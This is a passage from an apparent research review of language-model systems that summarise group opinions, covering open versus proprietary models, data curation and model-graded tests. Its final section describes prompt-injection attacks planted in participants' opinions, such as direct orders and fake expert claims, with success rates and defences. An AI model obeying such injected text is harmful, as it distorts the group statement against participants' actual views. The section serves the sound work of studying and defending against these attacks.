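The owner of a proprietary model can switch it off at any time. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) gives the example of Codex, a model for writing code that OpenAI released in 2021. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model. Other researchers could then no longer count on repeating those papers' results.

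Blankvoort's more recent example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, directly affects opinion aggregation. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used that model in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* to write compromises between people with opposing views of a public place.

The two versions of *Generative Social Choice* show what has to be redone when the model changes. In 2023, Fish and colleagues used the GPT-4 base model, the version from before OpenAI trained it as a chatbot, and tested its predictions on 600 ratings of statements about chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the later version, they used GPT-4o, tested it on the abortion ratings, which ran from 0 to 6, and changed how the system drafts statements.

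The proofs hold for any model, but the measurements apply only to the model tested. The topic and scale changed along with the model between the GPT-4 and GPT-4o results, so comparing them cannot show whether GPT-4o predicts people's ratings better.

A silent change is harder to deal with than a retirement, because a request to a retired model fails, while an updated model under the same name returns an answer that looks normal. Someone who repeats a study and gets a different slate cannot tell whether the model has changed or the difference is due to chance. Chance alone can change the results considerably, as it did when Du repeated identical prompts.

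Researchers can use public participant data to detect some changes in a proprietary model. Before using a model, a researcher could have it predict the abortion ratings that Fish and colleagues withheld from GPT-4o, then repeat the test later. A clear drop in accuracy would show that the model's predictions had changed, but the test would not detect changes in how the model writes.

### Bias with no traceable cause

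Outsiders can detect bias in a proprietary model by testing it. Without access to weights or training data, Chooi and colleagues found that a GPT model's default compromise on abortion suited progressives much better than conservatives, but they could not determine why.

The lean might come from the text the model learned from, from later training on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or from both. Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues (2024), in *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, point out that outsiders can hardly judge the effects of this later training without the raw feedback and the criteria the developer used. The remedy depends on the cause, since a different base model would help with a lean learned from the text, and different feedback would help with one learned from the ratings.

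Fish and colleagues chose the GPT-4 base model with this problem in mind. They cite earlier research in which models trained on human feedback leaned further towards the opinions of certain groups than their base models did. GPT-4o was trained this way, so switching to it meant giving up this precaution.

Proprietary models also make it harder to tell who shaped a group statement. Blair and Larson warn that systems like these can shift control of the agenda from organisers to the model. A prompt may call for a statement that is fair to everyone, but it rarely specifies which trade-offs are fair or which parts of people's opinions to emphasise. The model's training determines these choices, and nobody outside the company that trained it can examine that training.

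According to Zaghouani's summary, Palomo Hernández argues that a system's training data, optimisation targets and aggregation method all reflect a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Outsiders can fully inspect the Habermas Machine's aggregation method and know its optimisation targets in outline, but they cannot inspect the text used to pretrain Chinchilla.

### Access to token probabilities

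Some aggregation methods need more from a model than its written answer. Fish and colleagues calculate expected ratings from token probabilities, which the model's owner can withhold. In 2023, OpenAI did not offer these probabilities for the chat version of GPT-4, which was the main reason the researchers used the base model.

If a provider withdrew the probabilities, researchers could ask for the same rating many times and average the answers. In the earlier example with an expected rating of 4.1, the average of 100 answers would typically be within about 0.07 points of 4.1.

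That precision could be expensive. In a 2023 experiment, Fish and colleagues spent about $500 on 8,000 predictions, and they say the expense limited their analysis. It would have cost about $50,000 if OpenAI had charged for each of 100 answers as a separate query. OpenAI still sets the prices, though they soon fell, with GPT-4 Turbo costing about a third as much.

Blair and Larson's method depends even more heavily on probabilities. It needs the probability of each token in a statement under a prompt for each person, including tokens the model would not have written. A service that returns only text cannot provide these probabilities, but anyone running an open-weight model can always calculate them.

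### Where people's opinions go

A group that uses a proprietary service has to send its members' opinions to the model's owner and rely on the owner's promises about storing the text, using it for training and sharing it. Opinions on abortion or migration can be sensitive, and a person's writing may identify them even without a name.

The rules for some data forbid sending it to a proprietary model's provider. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tests how well language models can imitate individual respondents to SOEP, a German survey. The survey's data licence ruled out the leading closed models, so the study used three open-weight models, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, on a single H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. A city could do the same with confidential consultation responses. Renting the processor from a cloud company would bring back part of the problem, because the responses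 would again be on someone else's machine.

Privacy can also conflict with the openness that lets others check a study. Fish and colleagues published their participants' full responses so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work. Participants can agree to this, but they may write less frankly if they know strangers will read their answers. An open-weight model removes the need to share opinions with a model's owner, but the organisers still have to decide how much to publish.

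### When the owner has a stake in the question

OpenAI funded Fish and colleagues' 2023 study of chatbot personalisation through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. It also sells a chatbot and owned the model the study used to write statements and predict people's ratings. The researchers disclose the funding, and nothing suggests that OpenAI interfered with the results.

Four of the slate's five statements called for privacy and control over personal data, and the fifth said that chatbots must not give false or misleading information, so the slate does not appear to favour chatbot companies. Fish and colleagues read all 100 responses themselves to check where these themes came from. Privacy or data security came up in 61 responses and user control in 38, with 72 mentioning at least one of the two. As far as the researchers could tell, the introductory material had not mentioned either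 topic. The responses are public, so readers can repeat the count.

This check works because it does not rely on the model. A slight bias in the wording of a statement, or a small prediction error that disadvantaged the company's critics, would be much harder to notice. The abortion study also used an OpenAI model, but the company has no obvious commercial interest in that answer. An organiser can avoid most of the conflict of interest by not using a company's model to summarise opinions about that company or its competitors.

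### Problems that open weights solve

Open weights solve some of these problems completely and others hardly at all. A fully open model solves one more.

| Problem | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| The owner retires or changes the model | Solved for anyone who keeps a copy | Solved for anyone who keeps a copy |
| The owner withholds token probabilities | Solved | Solved |
| Opinions leave the group's control | Solved if the group runs the model itself | Solved if the group runs the model itself |
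| Nobody can trace bias to the training data | Not solved | Researchers can search the data |
| The developer has a stake in the question | Later interference is impossible, but the original training may be biased | Researchers can also examine the training |
| Nobody can explain a particular output | Mostly unsolved | Mostly unsolved |

Without a model's training data, other developers may struggle to correct its biases or errors, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025). They can measure a bias and fine-tune the model to reduce it, but this doesn't address the cause.

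Secret training data also make it difficult to test new models on old studies. The ratings from the Habermas Machine and the abortion survey are on the internet, so later models may have learned from them. A model that had seen participants' answers in training might reproduce them accurately but still predict new people's answers badly. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fully open models because researchers can check whether the training data include the test material.

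The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Someone with the weights can repeat every step of the calculation that produced a group statement and still not know why the statement leaves out one member's main concern. But they can make small changes to the text of that member's opinion and rerun the model as many times as they like. This can show which words the output depends on, but only if the model stays the same between runs.

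### How well open models do the work

The choice between proprietary and open-weight models hardly matters for applying a voting rule, because ordinary code does this better than either. Old but encouraging evidence suggests that open-weight models can replace proprietary ones for predicting preferences. In the Brazilian study by Gudiño and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 2 predicted people's choices more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

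Researchers have compared more models on summarising opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* includes scores for ten open-weight and eight proprietary models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | Proprietary | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 0.617 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Proprietary | 0.614 |
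| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Open-weight | 0.576 |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 0.571 |

Proprietary models took the first four places, but Qwen3-32B's margin of error overlaps with those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It ranked above both Gemini models and Grok 4, mainly because its summaries scored well for neutrality. The scores come from DeliberationJudge, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

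Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether small open-weight models could learn from a larger proprietary model how to write compromises. Claude 3 Opus used four prompting methods to write compromises between 2,400 pairs of opposing views on whether a place felt safe or welcoming. In the most successful method, a separate model scored how closely each compromise matched the feelings and experiences in the two views, and Claude used the scores to revise its text.

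Fifty people then rated a sample of Claude's compromises while taking the side of one of the two views. Each time, they saw five texts, two of which came from the method with feedback. Those two received 77 percent of first choices, compared with the 40 percent expected by chance. Compromises from a plain prompt received 5 percent.

The researchers used Claude's compromises to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured the results with ROUGE-1, which counts how many words a text shares with a reference text, in this case one of Claude's compromises:

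| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Best of five attempts | 0.193 | 0.191 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| Fine-tuning and training to avoid weaker answers | 0.315 | 0.318 |

Training clearly made the small models write more like Claude. But the 50 participants never saw the small models' compromises, so we don't know whether people would accept them. A good compromise that used a different idea from Claude's would also get a low ROUGE score.

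Training a small model on a proprietary model's output reduces dependence on the proprietary model but doesn't end it. A group could run the trained Llama on its own computer, without sending opinions elsewhere or risking the model's sudden withdrawal. But Llama learned from Claude what a compromise looks like, so it may also have picked up Claude's biases, which nobody can trace to their source.

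Blair and Larson's comparison is the closest thing to a rerun of the Habermas Machine on open-weight models. They ran Google DeepMind's published code with Llama 3.1 8B and, in further tests, with Gemma 2 9B. Unlike the original, their version used prompts instead of fine-tuning, wrote four candidate statements (the default in the published example) instead of 16, and had a model write the critiques on the participants' behalf. Models also scored the results, so the test shows that the procedure can run on a small open model, but not that people would endorse its statements as they endorsed the original ones.

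Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of Fish and colleagues' slate process on an open-weight model. Blair and Larson checked Llama's probabilities against some of the abortion ratings, but their prompt left out the person's other ratings, which GPT-4o's prompt had included. Their check is therefore weak evidence of how Llama would do in the full process.

Fully open models are rarer still in this field. One exception is the restaurant recommender by Waterschoot and colleagues, which uses OLMo 3.

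### Whether to require open models

Blankvoort wants researchers to use strictly open-source models wherever possible, so that they can keep their own copies, and sees only a limited role for proprietary ones. Manchanda and colleagues also favour open models, though they expect closed ones to remain common. Both give reproducibility as a main reason.

Some political scientists, however, argue that requiring local or open-source models would probably harm replication, except in particular circumstances.

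This objection is worth taking seriously because anyone with a laptop and a small budget can send prompts to a commercial service, while a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware and some skill to set up. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, is designed for a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Researchers without such a GPU might settle for a much smaller model. Others could then reproduce its answers exactly, but that would be of little use if its predictions were poor.

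The two sides may also mean different things by replication. One kind reruns the same model on the same data to check that the researchers reported their results correctly, which requires open weights. Open weights matter much less for the other kind, which tests whether the finding holds more widely by running a different model with new participants. If five-statement slates represented people well only when one version of GPT-4o wrote them, a study with another model could reveal this, but an exact rerun would not.

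*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* allows proprietary models but recommends also testing an open one and publishing enough material for others to repeat that part. This approach would also suit opinion aggregation. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) does something similar. It tests two DeepSeek models and a locally run Qwen3-14B, and provides the code and configuration needed to repeat the local runs.

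The guidelines make an exception for studies in which participants would have to do everything twice. This would cover the Habermas Machine experiments, where each question already took people about 15 minutes. The exception is harder to justify for the abortion study, because the 100 people who judged that slate already rated ten statements from two slates, and a third slate from an open-weight model would have added only five.

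The case for open weights is stronger in a real consultation than in research. Residents who think a summary misrepresents them may want an independent person to rerun the process, perhaps years later, and they have more right than any researcher to decide who receives their opinions. A city could still reasonably choose a proprietary model if that model represented people noticeably better than open ones, but current evidence does not show a large advantage.

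Whichever model they use, organisers can save every prompt, draft and predicted rating, and record the exact version of the model. Anyone with those records can recount a simulated election with a few lines of code, even years after the model becomes unavailable. But without the model, they could not produce new drafts to see what else the group might have been offered. If the members also vote on the final text themselves, the result of that vote does not depend on access to the model.

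## Hand-picked data and tests graded by models

Saved prompts, drafts and predictions can show what a system did with people's opinions, but not why those people took part, why the organisers asked those questions, or whose answers were discarded. Each of these choices can change the result before any voting rule applies, whether the model is open or proprietary.

### Recruiting participants

The Habermas Machine learned to predict preferences from 2,110 people on a UK crowd-sourcing platform. They were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach rather than as a cross-section of the public. Tessler and colleagues found that the sample resembled the UK population reasonably well but had too few people over 65.

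If the reward model predicts older people's rankings less accurately as a result, a draft they would have liked could lose the simulated election before anyone reads it, and the group would have no chance to vote for it.

The machine performed equally well with a representative sample, which is reassuring, but poor performance for one age group may barely change the overall average. If a fifth of participants are over 65 and predictions are ten percentage points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by only two points, which would be hard to detect with 200 people. Tessler and colleagues call for separate tests on different parts of the population.

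Because Fish and colleagues matched their abortion survey sample on votes in the 2020 election, they excluded anyone under 22, who would have been too young to vote that year. The slate therefore contains no opinions from 18- to 21-year-olds.

### Choosing the questions

Chooi and colleagues began with 13 political topics and used six to compare voting rules. To choose the six, they had 100 simulated voters score 100 statements per topic from 0 to 10, and kept the three most and three least polarising topics. Abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare were the most polarising by this measure. Immigration, gun laws and hate speech were among the topics left out.

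The researchers treated an average score near 5 as a sign of polarisation. Two opposed camps can produce that average, but so can general indifference. A language model also supplied all the scores, so the researchers could have passed over a topic that divides real people because the simulated voters were too agreeable.

The choice of topics affects how much the voting rule seems to matter. Plurality's average critical ε, where lower is better for minorities, was nearly seven times as high on abortion as on trust in institutions. Plurality would look like a serious danger to minorities in a study of abortion alone, but fairly harmless in a study of trust in institutions.

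The wording of a question also limits what people can contribute. The abortion survey asked whether abortion should be legal or illegal, in which circumstances, and how society should deal with it. All five statements on the final slate take a position on the law. If the survey had asked what would most help someone with an unwanted pregnancy, the same 100 people might have produced a slate about money, childcare and healthcare.

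### Dropping answers

Fish and colleagues recruited 110 people for each of their two abortion surveys, one to produce the slate and one to judge it. They removed nine submissions that appeared to come from a language model and four that showed extremely little effort. One participant's answer contained the phrase "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o", and another participant had pasted the same answer repeatedly. A team member who could not see the responses then chose 100 people for each survey, restoring the balance of gender and voting behaviour.

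These exclusions could not have changed the main result much. The researchers removed seven submissions for poor quality from the survey that judged the slate. Of the 100 people who remained, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. Even if all seven excluded people had felt badly represented, the share would still have been about 79 percent.

The 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine involved a much larger exclusion. According to Fish and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues discarded a third of their participants for inconsistent ratings. Some may have been clicking carelessly, but others may have been undecided or found the statements hard to compare, and a public consultation would need to include them.

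Removing a third of participants can change a result substantially. Suppose the remaining people prefer the system's statement 65 percent of the time. If the excluded people would have chosen at random, the figure for everyone is 60 percent. If they would all have preferred the alternative, it is 43 percent, which is less than half. The second case is unlikely, but only the missing answers could rule it out.

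Boehmer and colleagues made larger changes to the data they used to test PROSE, their system for writing slates within a word budget. They started with a public collection of drug reviews, each with a rating from 1 to 10. For one of the birth control datasets, they:

1. took all the reviews of one type of pill and used a language model to discard those about a specific brand, which left 1,275;
2. kept only reviews between the median and the 75th percentile in length;
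3. drew eight reviews at random for each rating from 1 to 10.

They prepared the weight-loss reviews similarly. More than 70 percent of the original reviewers had rated the drug 9 or 10, and the researchers thought such one-sided opinions would be too easy to summarise, so they reduced that share to 20 percent. With a budget of 160 words, the drug's strongest supporters therefore controlled 32 words instead of at least 112. The resulting slate can show whether PROSE divides space fairly among the 80 selected reviews, but it is weak evidence of what patients think of the drug.

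The Bowling Green data came from a Polis conversation with 2,031 users. Boehmer and colleagues picked 41 of these users by hand so that their suggestions would overlap enough to make the task worthwhile. A random sample might have included many people with nothing in common. Because PROSE works by finding statements that several people can share, the hand-picked sample may also have made the task easier.

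### Example statements written by a model

Participants in the first abortion survey rated five example statements that GPT-4o had written before anyone answered. The model was instructed to express five different beliefs that people in the US might hold, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree. Two statements supported legal abortion, one supported it in the first trimester, one supported it only in certain circumstances, and one opposed it.

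Participants saw the examples only after describing their own views, so the examples could not influence what they wrote. But Fish and colleagues used the participants' ratings to predict people's judgements of new statements, to test those predictions, and to check whether the final slate was proportional.

The choice of examples probably made the prediction test easier. People rated the two statements in favour of legal abortion very similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. When the researchers hid a person's rating of one, the prompt still contained their rating of the other. In 200 of the 500 tests, the model could therefore get close to the right answer by repeating the rating it had been given for the other statement. Ratings of the first-trimester statement were only weakly related to the other ratings, so predicting those alone would be a harder test.

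The check on proportionality was less sensitive to the examples. Fish and colleagues counted which example each person rated highest, dividing people equally between examples that tied:

| Position of the example | All five examples | Three of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 59.7 people, across two statements | 62 people |
| Legal in the first trimester | 8.3 people | Not included |
| Legal only in certain circumstances | 17.0 people | 21.5 people |
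| Illegal | 15.0 people | 16.5 people |

Both counts support a slate with three statements for legal abortion, one intermediate statement and one against. But they show only which of GPT-4o's positions each person liked best. No example combined the belief that abortion is wrong with opposition to banning it, so anyone with that view had to favour an example that fitted less well.

### Simulated people and their preferences

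Chooi and colleagues replaced all human participants with invented personas in their main experiments. They took the personas from a published set of 1,000, informed by the US census, and kept the 815 adults. One persona is a 72-year-old nurse who is Catholic, Republican and conservative, and collects vintage medical equipment. GPT-5 mini wrote and ranked statements for these personas.

The mix of personas affects the results for the whole simulated population. A keyword search classified 431 of the adults as progressive and 255 as conservative, and left 129 unclassified. GPT's ready-made compromise on abortion suited progressives better, so it may have scored well with the mixed population partly because progressives outnumbered conservatives.

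The method for collecting rankings could have affected the results even more. When the researchers asked the model to rank all 100 statements at once, it often returned them in the order it had received them, or in reverse. They also tried having it score each statement, in which case the settings made a large difference:

| Method | Reasoning effort | Different rankings from 100 voters | Correlation with the order of presentation |
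|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each statement | Minimal | 99 | −0.13 |
| Scoring each statement | Low | 100 | −0.99 |
| Scoring each statement | Medium | 98 | −0.95 |
| Repeatedly picking the top and bottom ten | Low | 98 | 0.04 |

With low reasoning effort, scoring gave 100 different rankings that were almost entirely the presentation order reversed. Someone who only checked whether the voters differed would have missed this. The voting rules would still have returned a winner, but it would have depended on how the researchers had arranged the list.

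Chooi and colleagues used the last method in the table. They rejected comparing two statements at a time because the full experiment would have cost about $1,485. Their method avoids the ordering problem, but its rankings may still differ from those of real people. When they increased the reasoning effort from low to medium, the new rankings for the same invented voters had a correlation of 0.80 with the old ones, so some preferences changed.

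### One model in several roles

A test becomes circular when the model that produced a result also decides how good it is. The studies differ in how much of the process they left to models:

| | Fish and colleagues, abortion | Boehmer and colleagues, PROSE | Chooi and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | People | People | GPT-5 mini |
| Candidate statements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
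| Judgements used to choose statements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
| Judgements used to score the result | 100 new people | GPT-4o with a different prompt | GPT-5 mini |

Suppose a model overestimates how much people like statements about "personal autonomy". It may use the phrase often when it writes statements, predict high ratings for them, and give the finished slate a high score. The three results would be consistent only because they share the same mistake.

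Random errors can also inflate a score. Suppose people would rate each of four drafts at 4, and a model predicts those ratings with errors that have a standard deviation of one point. The highest prediction will be about 5 on average. If researchers choose that draft and report its predicted rating, they will appear to have gained about a point, even though the draft is no better than the others.

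This may have affected a test of the prompt that Fish and colleagues used for drafting. They formed 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's statements with those the four members had written. The predictor estimated how each member would rate a statement, and the lowest estimate was the statement's score. A single GPT-4o statement beat all four human ones 61 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected if it were no better. The best of four GPT-4o statements did so 79 percent of the time. Some of that 18-point gain may not be real, because the same predictor was used to choose the best statement and to score it.

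Boehmer and colleagues scored PROSE with a separate GPT-4o prompt because using its own predictor would have favoured their system. The prompt told GPT-4o to summarise the person's opinion, list what the statement left out or contradicted, and then give a score.

They tested both prompts on 51 Bowling Green users who had voted on other people's comments. For each user, they compared the average score for five comments the user had voted for with the average for five the user had voted against. Each prompt scored the comments the user had voted for higher on average for 43 of the 51 users. These real votes are useful evidence, but telling liked comments from disliked ones is easier than measuring a half-point difference between two slates.

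The researchers consider the two prompts relatively independent because the gaps between liked and disliked comments had a correlation of only 0.13 across the prompts. However, both prompts were wrong about the same four users, whereas about one would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a new prompt does not remove all of a model's shared errors.

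The researchers also found that assigning people to PROSE's statements using the judge's scores, instead of PROSE's own predictions, would typically have raised the average score by around 15 percent with no change to the statements themselves. Some of that gain might be real, since the judge may be better at matching people to statements, but some would come from using the same scores to make the assignment and to grade it.

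Circularity is less of a problem for Chooi and colleagues' comparison of voting rules, because every rule received the same simulated rankings and a rule such as the Borda count cannot benefit from a model's bias toward certain wording. It is a bigger concern for the compromises that GPT wrote directly, because a related model rated them for the personas. That should have helped GPT's statements, but they still did badly on abortion with conservative personas, which makes that result harder to dismiss.

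### Tests with fresh participants

The 100 people who judged the abortion slates had not taken part in the first survey, so their ratings also tested whether the slate represented people whose opinions had not shaped it. The ratings came directly from these people rather than from a model's predictions, so they could have revealed whether GPT-4o had favoured a phrase that people dislike.

The greedy process scored only 0.16 points higher than a single prompt in that test, while PROSE led by 0.48 to 0.77 points with GPT-4o as the judge. The systems, topics, rating scales and word limits all differed, so this comparison does not show that GPT-4o's ratings exaggerated PROSE's advantage. Still, human raters might not find as large an advantage.

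Recruiting new participants does not correct for every choice that researchers make. Both abortion surveys used the same platform, minimum age and kind of filtering, so a group missing from the first was probably missing from the second. Participants can also judge only the statements they are shown. They could confirm that a slate on the legality of abortion is accurate without researchers learning that many people would rather have discussed something else.

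Boehmer and colleagues considered it infeasible to ask the people who wrote the texts to rate the slates. They could have recruited other people who had used the same drugs, but a slate that represented the 80 selected reviews well might not have suited the new recruits.

### The case for curation

Some selection is necessary. If Fish and colleagues had kept submissions that a chatbot seemed to have written, their system would have counted a language model's views as those of American residents. Careless ratings also add noise, which can hide a real difference between two systems.

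Hand-picking data also makes controlled comparisons possible. If 70 percent of reviewers love a drug, almost any summary will please most of them, so good and poor methods are hard to distinguish. Simulated voters allow experiments that would be impractical with people. Chooi and colleagues' full design called for 18,000 rankings of 100 statements each, including some from populations made up only of conservatives or progressives. They knew every voter's full ranking, so they could calculate exactly how well each winner protected minorities.

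Tessler and colleagues argue for carefully chosen training data by pointing to the Habermas Machine's small reward model, which, once fine-tuned, beat a much larger general model. The result is a good argument for collecting people's preferences for the task at hand, but it does not show that any particular filter helped. Testing that would require training one model on all the answers and another on the selected ones, then evaluating both on an unfiltered group of people.

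These arguments support hand-picking data to test a method, but they are weaker when the output is supposed to tell a government what the public thinks. A researcher can rebalance drug reviews to make a test harder, but a health agency that did the same would misreport patients' opinions.

### What outsiders need to know

To judge a selection, readers need to know how many people or texts the researchers started with, how many they removed and by what rule, and whether the person applying the rule could see the answers or results. For questions and example statements, readers benefit from seeing the full list of candidates, the reason for each choice and, if a model wrote them, the exact prompt. If a model served as judge, readers need to know how accurate it was when compared with real people, preferably for different groups as well as overall.

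| | Fish and colleagues, abortion | Boehmer and colleagues, PROSE | Chooi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for selecting people or texts | Numbers and reasons, with a blinded final choice | Detailed for drug reviews, only a general aim for Bowling Green | Age limit for personas |
| Questions or statements | Full survey, all five examples and their prompt | Not applicable, since the texts already existed | All 13 topics and their scores |
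| Alternatives considered | A second count with three examples | A second mix of birth control ratings | Three other ways to write statements, and several ways to rank them |
| Check of the model's judgements against people | 500 withheld ratings | Votes by 51 users | None possible for invented people |

Fish and colleagues give the most complete record of how they selected people. Chooi and colleagues are especially open about the methods they rejected, including one that mostly reproduced the order of the list. They also tested the voting rules on real rankings, which supports their comparison of the rules but does not check the simulated preferences. Google DeepMind has published the questions and the data it collected for the Habermas Machine.

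Researchers could add two checks without recruiting anyone new. They could repeat the main analysis with the excluded answers put back, which would show how much the filter affected the results. They could also report prediction accuracy for each age group and each example statement instead of a single average.

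## Manipulated input and checks that participants can make

Even a carefully recruited group may include someone who wants to distort the result. On a ballot of ratings or rankings, that person can only answer dishonestly. In a free-text response, they can also write instructions to the language model instead of an opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because the model receives the organisers' instructions and the participants' opinions as one piece of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Organisers cannot prevent it by restricting access, because the system needs participants' text to work.

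The drafting stage is the most exposed to manipulated input. The Habermas Machine's writing model receives everyone's opinions together, so instructions in one person's opinion could affect the whole statement. Its reward model receives one opinion at a time, so the same instructions could directly distort only that person's predicted ranking.

### A test on opinions from the UK

The third chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis, measures how far one participant can shift a group's statement. He and his co-authors used opinions that people in the UK had written for the Habermas Machine experiments. For 62 questions about whether something should happen, they replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. Some attacks gave the model direct orders or insisted that agreement was impossible. Others used emotional appeals, false expert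 endorsements or invented statistics.

Seven fairly small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, wrote consensus statements with and without the attacks. A classifier then labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases where the statement written without an attack matched the majority's view, which left 35,521 pairs. Their main measure, the misalignment rate, is the share of pairs where the attack changed the label.

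Statements that had been ambiguous, often because opinion in the group was evenly balanced, were the easiest to shift:

| Statement without an attack | Changed to "agree" by an attack in favour | Changed to "disagree" by an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Took the opposite side to the attack | 58% | 35.3% |

The most contested questions are the easiest to manipulate, because an evenly divided group gives the model no clear majority to follow. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than the other kinds of attack. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

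The measure covers only a statement's overall position, so it misses an attack that removes one member's main reason but leaves the conclusion unchanged. The models also wrote only one statement each time, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election or a vote by the members. Real members could have rejected many of the altered statements.

### Detection, structured opinions and training

The researchers then added three defences to Llama 3.1 8B, one after another:

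| Defences | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

For detection, a separate model checks each text and replaces a suspected attack with a note that an opinion has been deleted. For structured opinions, another model extracts a label for each person's position and a short list of reasons, which the writing model receives instead of people's own words. The training rewarded the writing model for listing everyone's position and working out the majority before writing the statement.

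The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell by only about ten points. Deleted text cannot influence the writing model, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's difficulty in identifying the majority opinion. Some of the original 57.9 percent may therefore have had little to do with the attacks. With a calculator for the tally instead of the training, the model had a misalignment rate of 29.6 percent.

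These defences have drawbacks. Even without an attack, the full system changed the overall position of about 15 percent of statements. Structured opinions lose nuance, and the model that extracts them can make mistakes. The detector may also do worse in real use, because attackers can study any published detector and adapt their text until it passes. The researchers tested only human-readable attacks, not strings of characters designed for machines.

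### Exaggeration and other strategic votes

Strategic voting is older than language models. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for AI voters, treats it as casting a dishonest ballot that gets the voter a better result under a known rule. A strategic voter uses the ballot as the organisers intended, so the aggregation rule determines how much they can gain.

Rules that add up ratings reward exaggeration. Suppose three people rate statement A at 4 and B at 3, while two rate A at 4 and B at 5. A wins 20 to 19. If one of B's supporters lowers their rating of A to 0, B wins 19 to 16. Least Misery, which scores each statement by its lowest rating, is even easier to manipulate. One person can rate everything except their favourite at 0, and the favourite wins as long as nobody else rates it at 0.

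Rankings remove this kind of exaggeration, but people can still rank statements in a false order. Suppose three people rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two B supporters move A to last place, B wins by 7 points to 6. The Schulze rule still picks A, because three of the five people rank it above both B and C.

The Schulze rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the same is true of every rule that allows three or more possible winners, uses no chance, and does not simply follow one person's ballot.

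Other rules limit the damage that one person can do. Under the proportional veto core, one member of a group of five can block at most three of 16 statements, though they might block one that everyone else likes. In the slate process for 100 people, a statement's score is its 20th-highest rating, so one extreme rating can move the score only to the next rating up or down.

None of these rules limits how much people can exaggerate their opinions. Someone who wants slightly lower taxes could ask for drastic cuts, hoping to pull the draft in that direction. People might also benefit from exaggerating their criticism of the Habermas Machine's first statement, because minority opinions gained weight in its revised statements.

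### Checks that work without the model

Participants and outsiders can check a result in several ways without access to the model, which is especially useful when its owner withholds the weights.

| Check | What it can catch | What participants have to do | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the slate alongside participants' own statements | A large group that the slate ignores | Rate many statements | Partial |
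| Compare the responses with the result | Opinions with no counterpart in the result | Nothing extra | Past consultations and deliberative polls |
| Let people correct predictions about them | Wrong predictions | Review the predictions | A similar feature on one public platform |
| Publish intermediate statements | The stage at which a point disappeared or appeared | Read a short text at each stage | None with the Habermas Machine |

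### A vote that can reject the slate

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" approach, in which people vote on the statements in the system's slate and on statements that other participants wrote. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation of balanced justified representation (BJR), the guarantee that the slate does not ignore any group large and united enough to deserve a statement.

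With 100 people and five statements, 20 people are enough to reject the slate. Suppose one participant has written a statement, P, that many others like. At each rating level, the organisers count the people who rate P at that level or higher but rate their own assigned statement below it:

| Rating level | People who rate P at this level or higher | Of those, people who rate their assigned statement below it |
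|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 21 |
| 4 | 45 | 17 |
| 3 | 58 | 9 |

At level 5, 21 people have a justified complaint, so this assignment fails even if the other 79 are very happy with the slate. BJR requires only that one assignment leaves no group with a justified complaint, so the organisers should then check whether a different assignment, still with 20 people to each statement, does so.

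If the slate fails, the organisers can run the system again or choose a slate using only the statements that people voted on. Fish and colleagues point out that the result is then no worse than a conventional process would produce, however badly the model's output was corrupted. An attacker who controlled every draft could waste the group's time, but could not get a slate accepted if a large group preferred one of the participants' statements.

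The full check takes a lot of work. If all 100 people have written a statement, each has to rate 105 statements, which takes 35 minutes at 20 seconds per statement. The organisers could ask them to rate only a sample of the participants' statements, but a pass would then cover only that sample.

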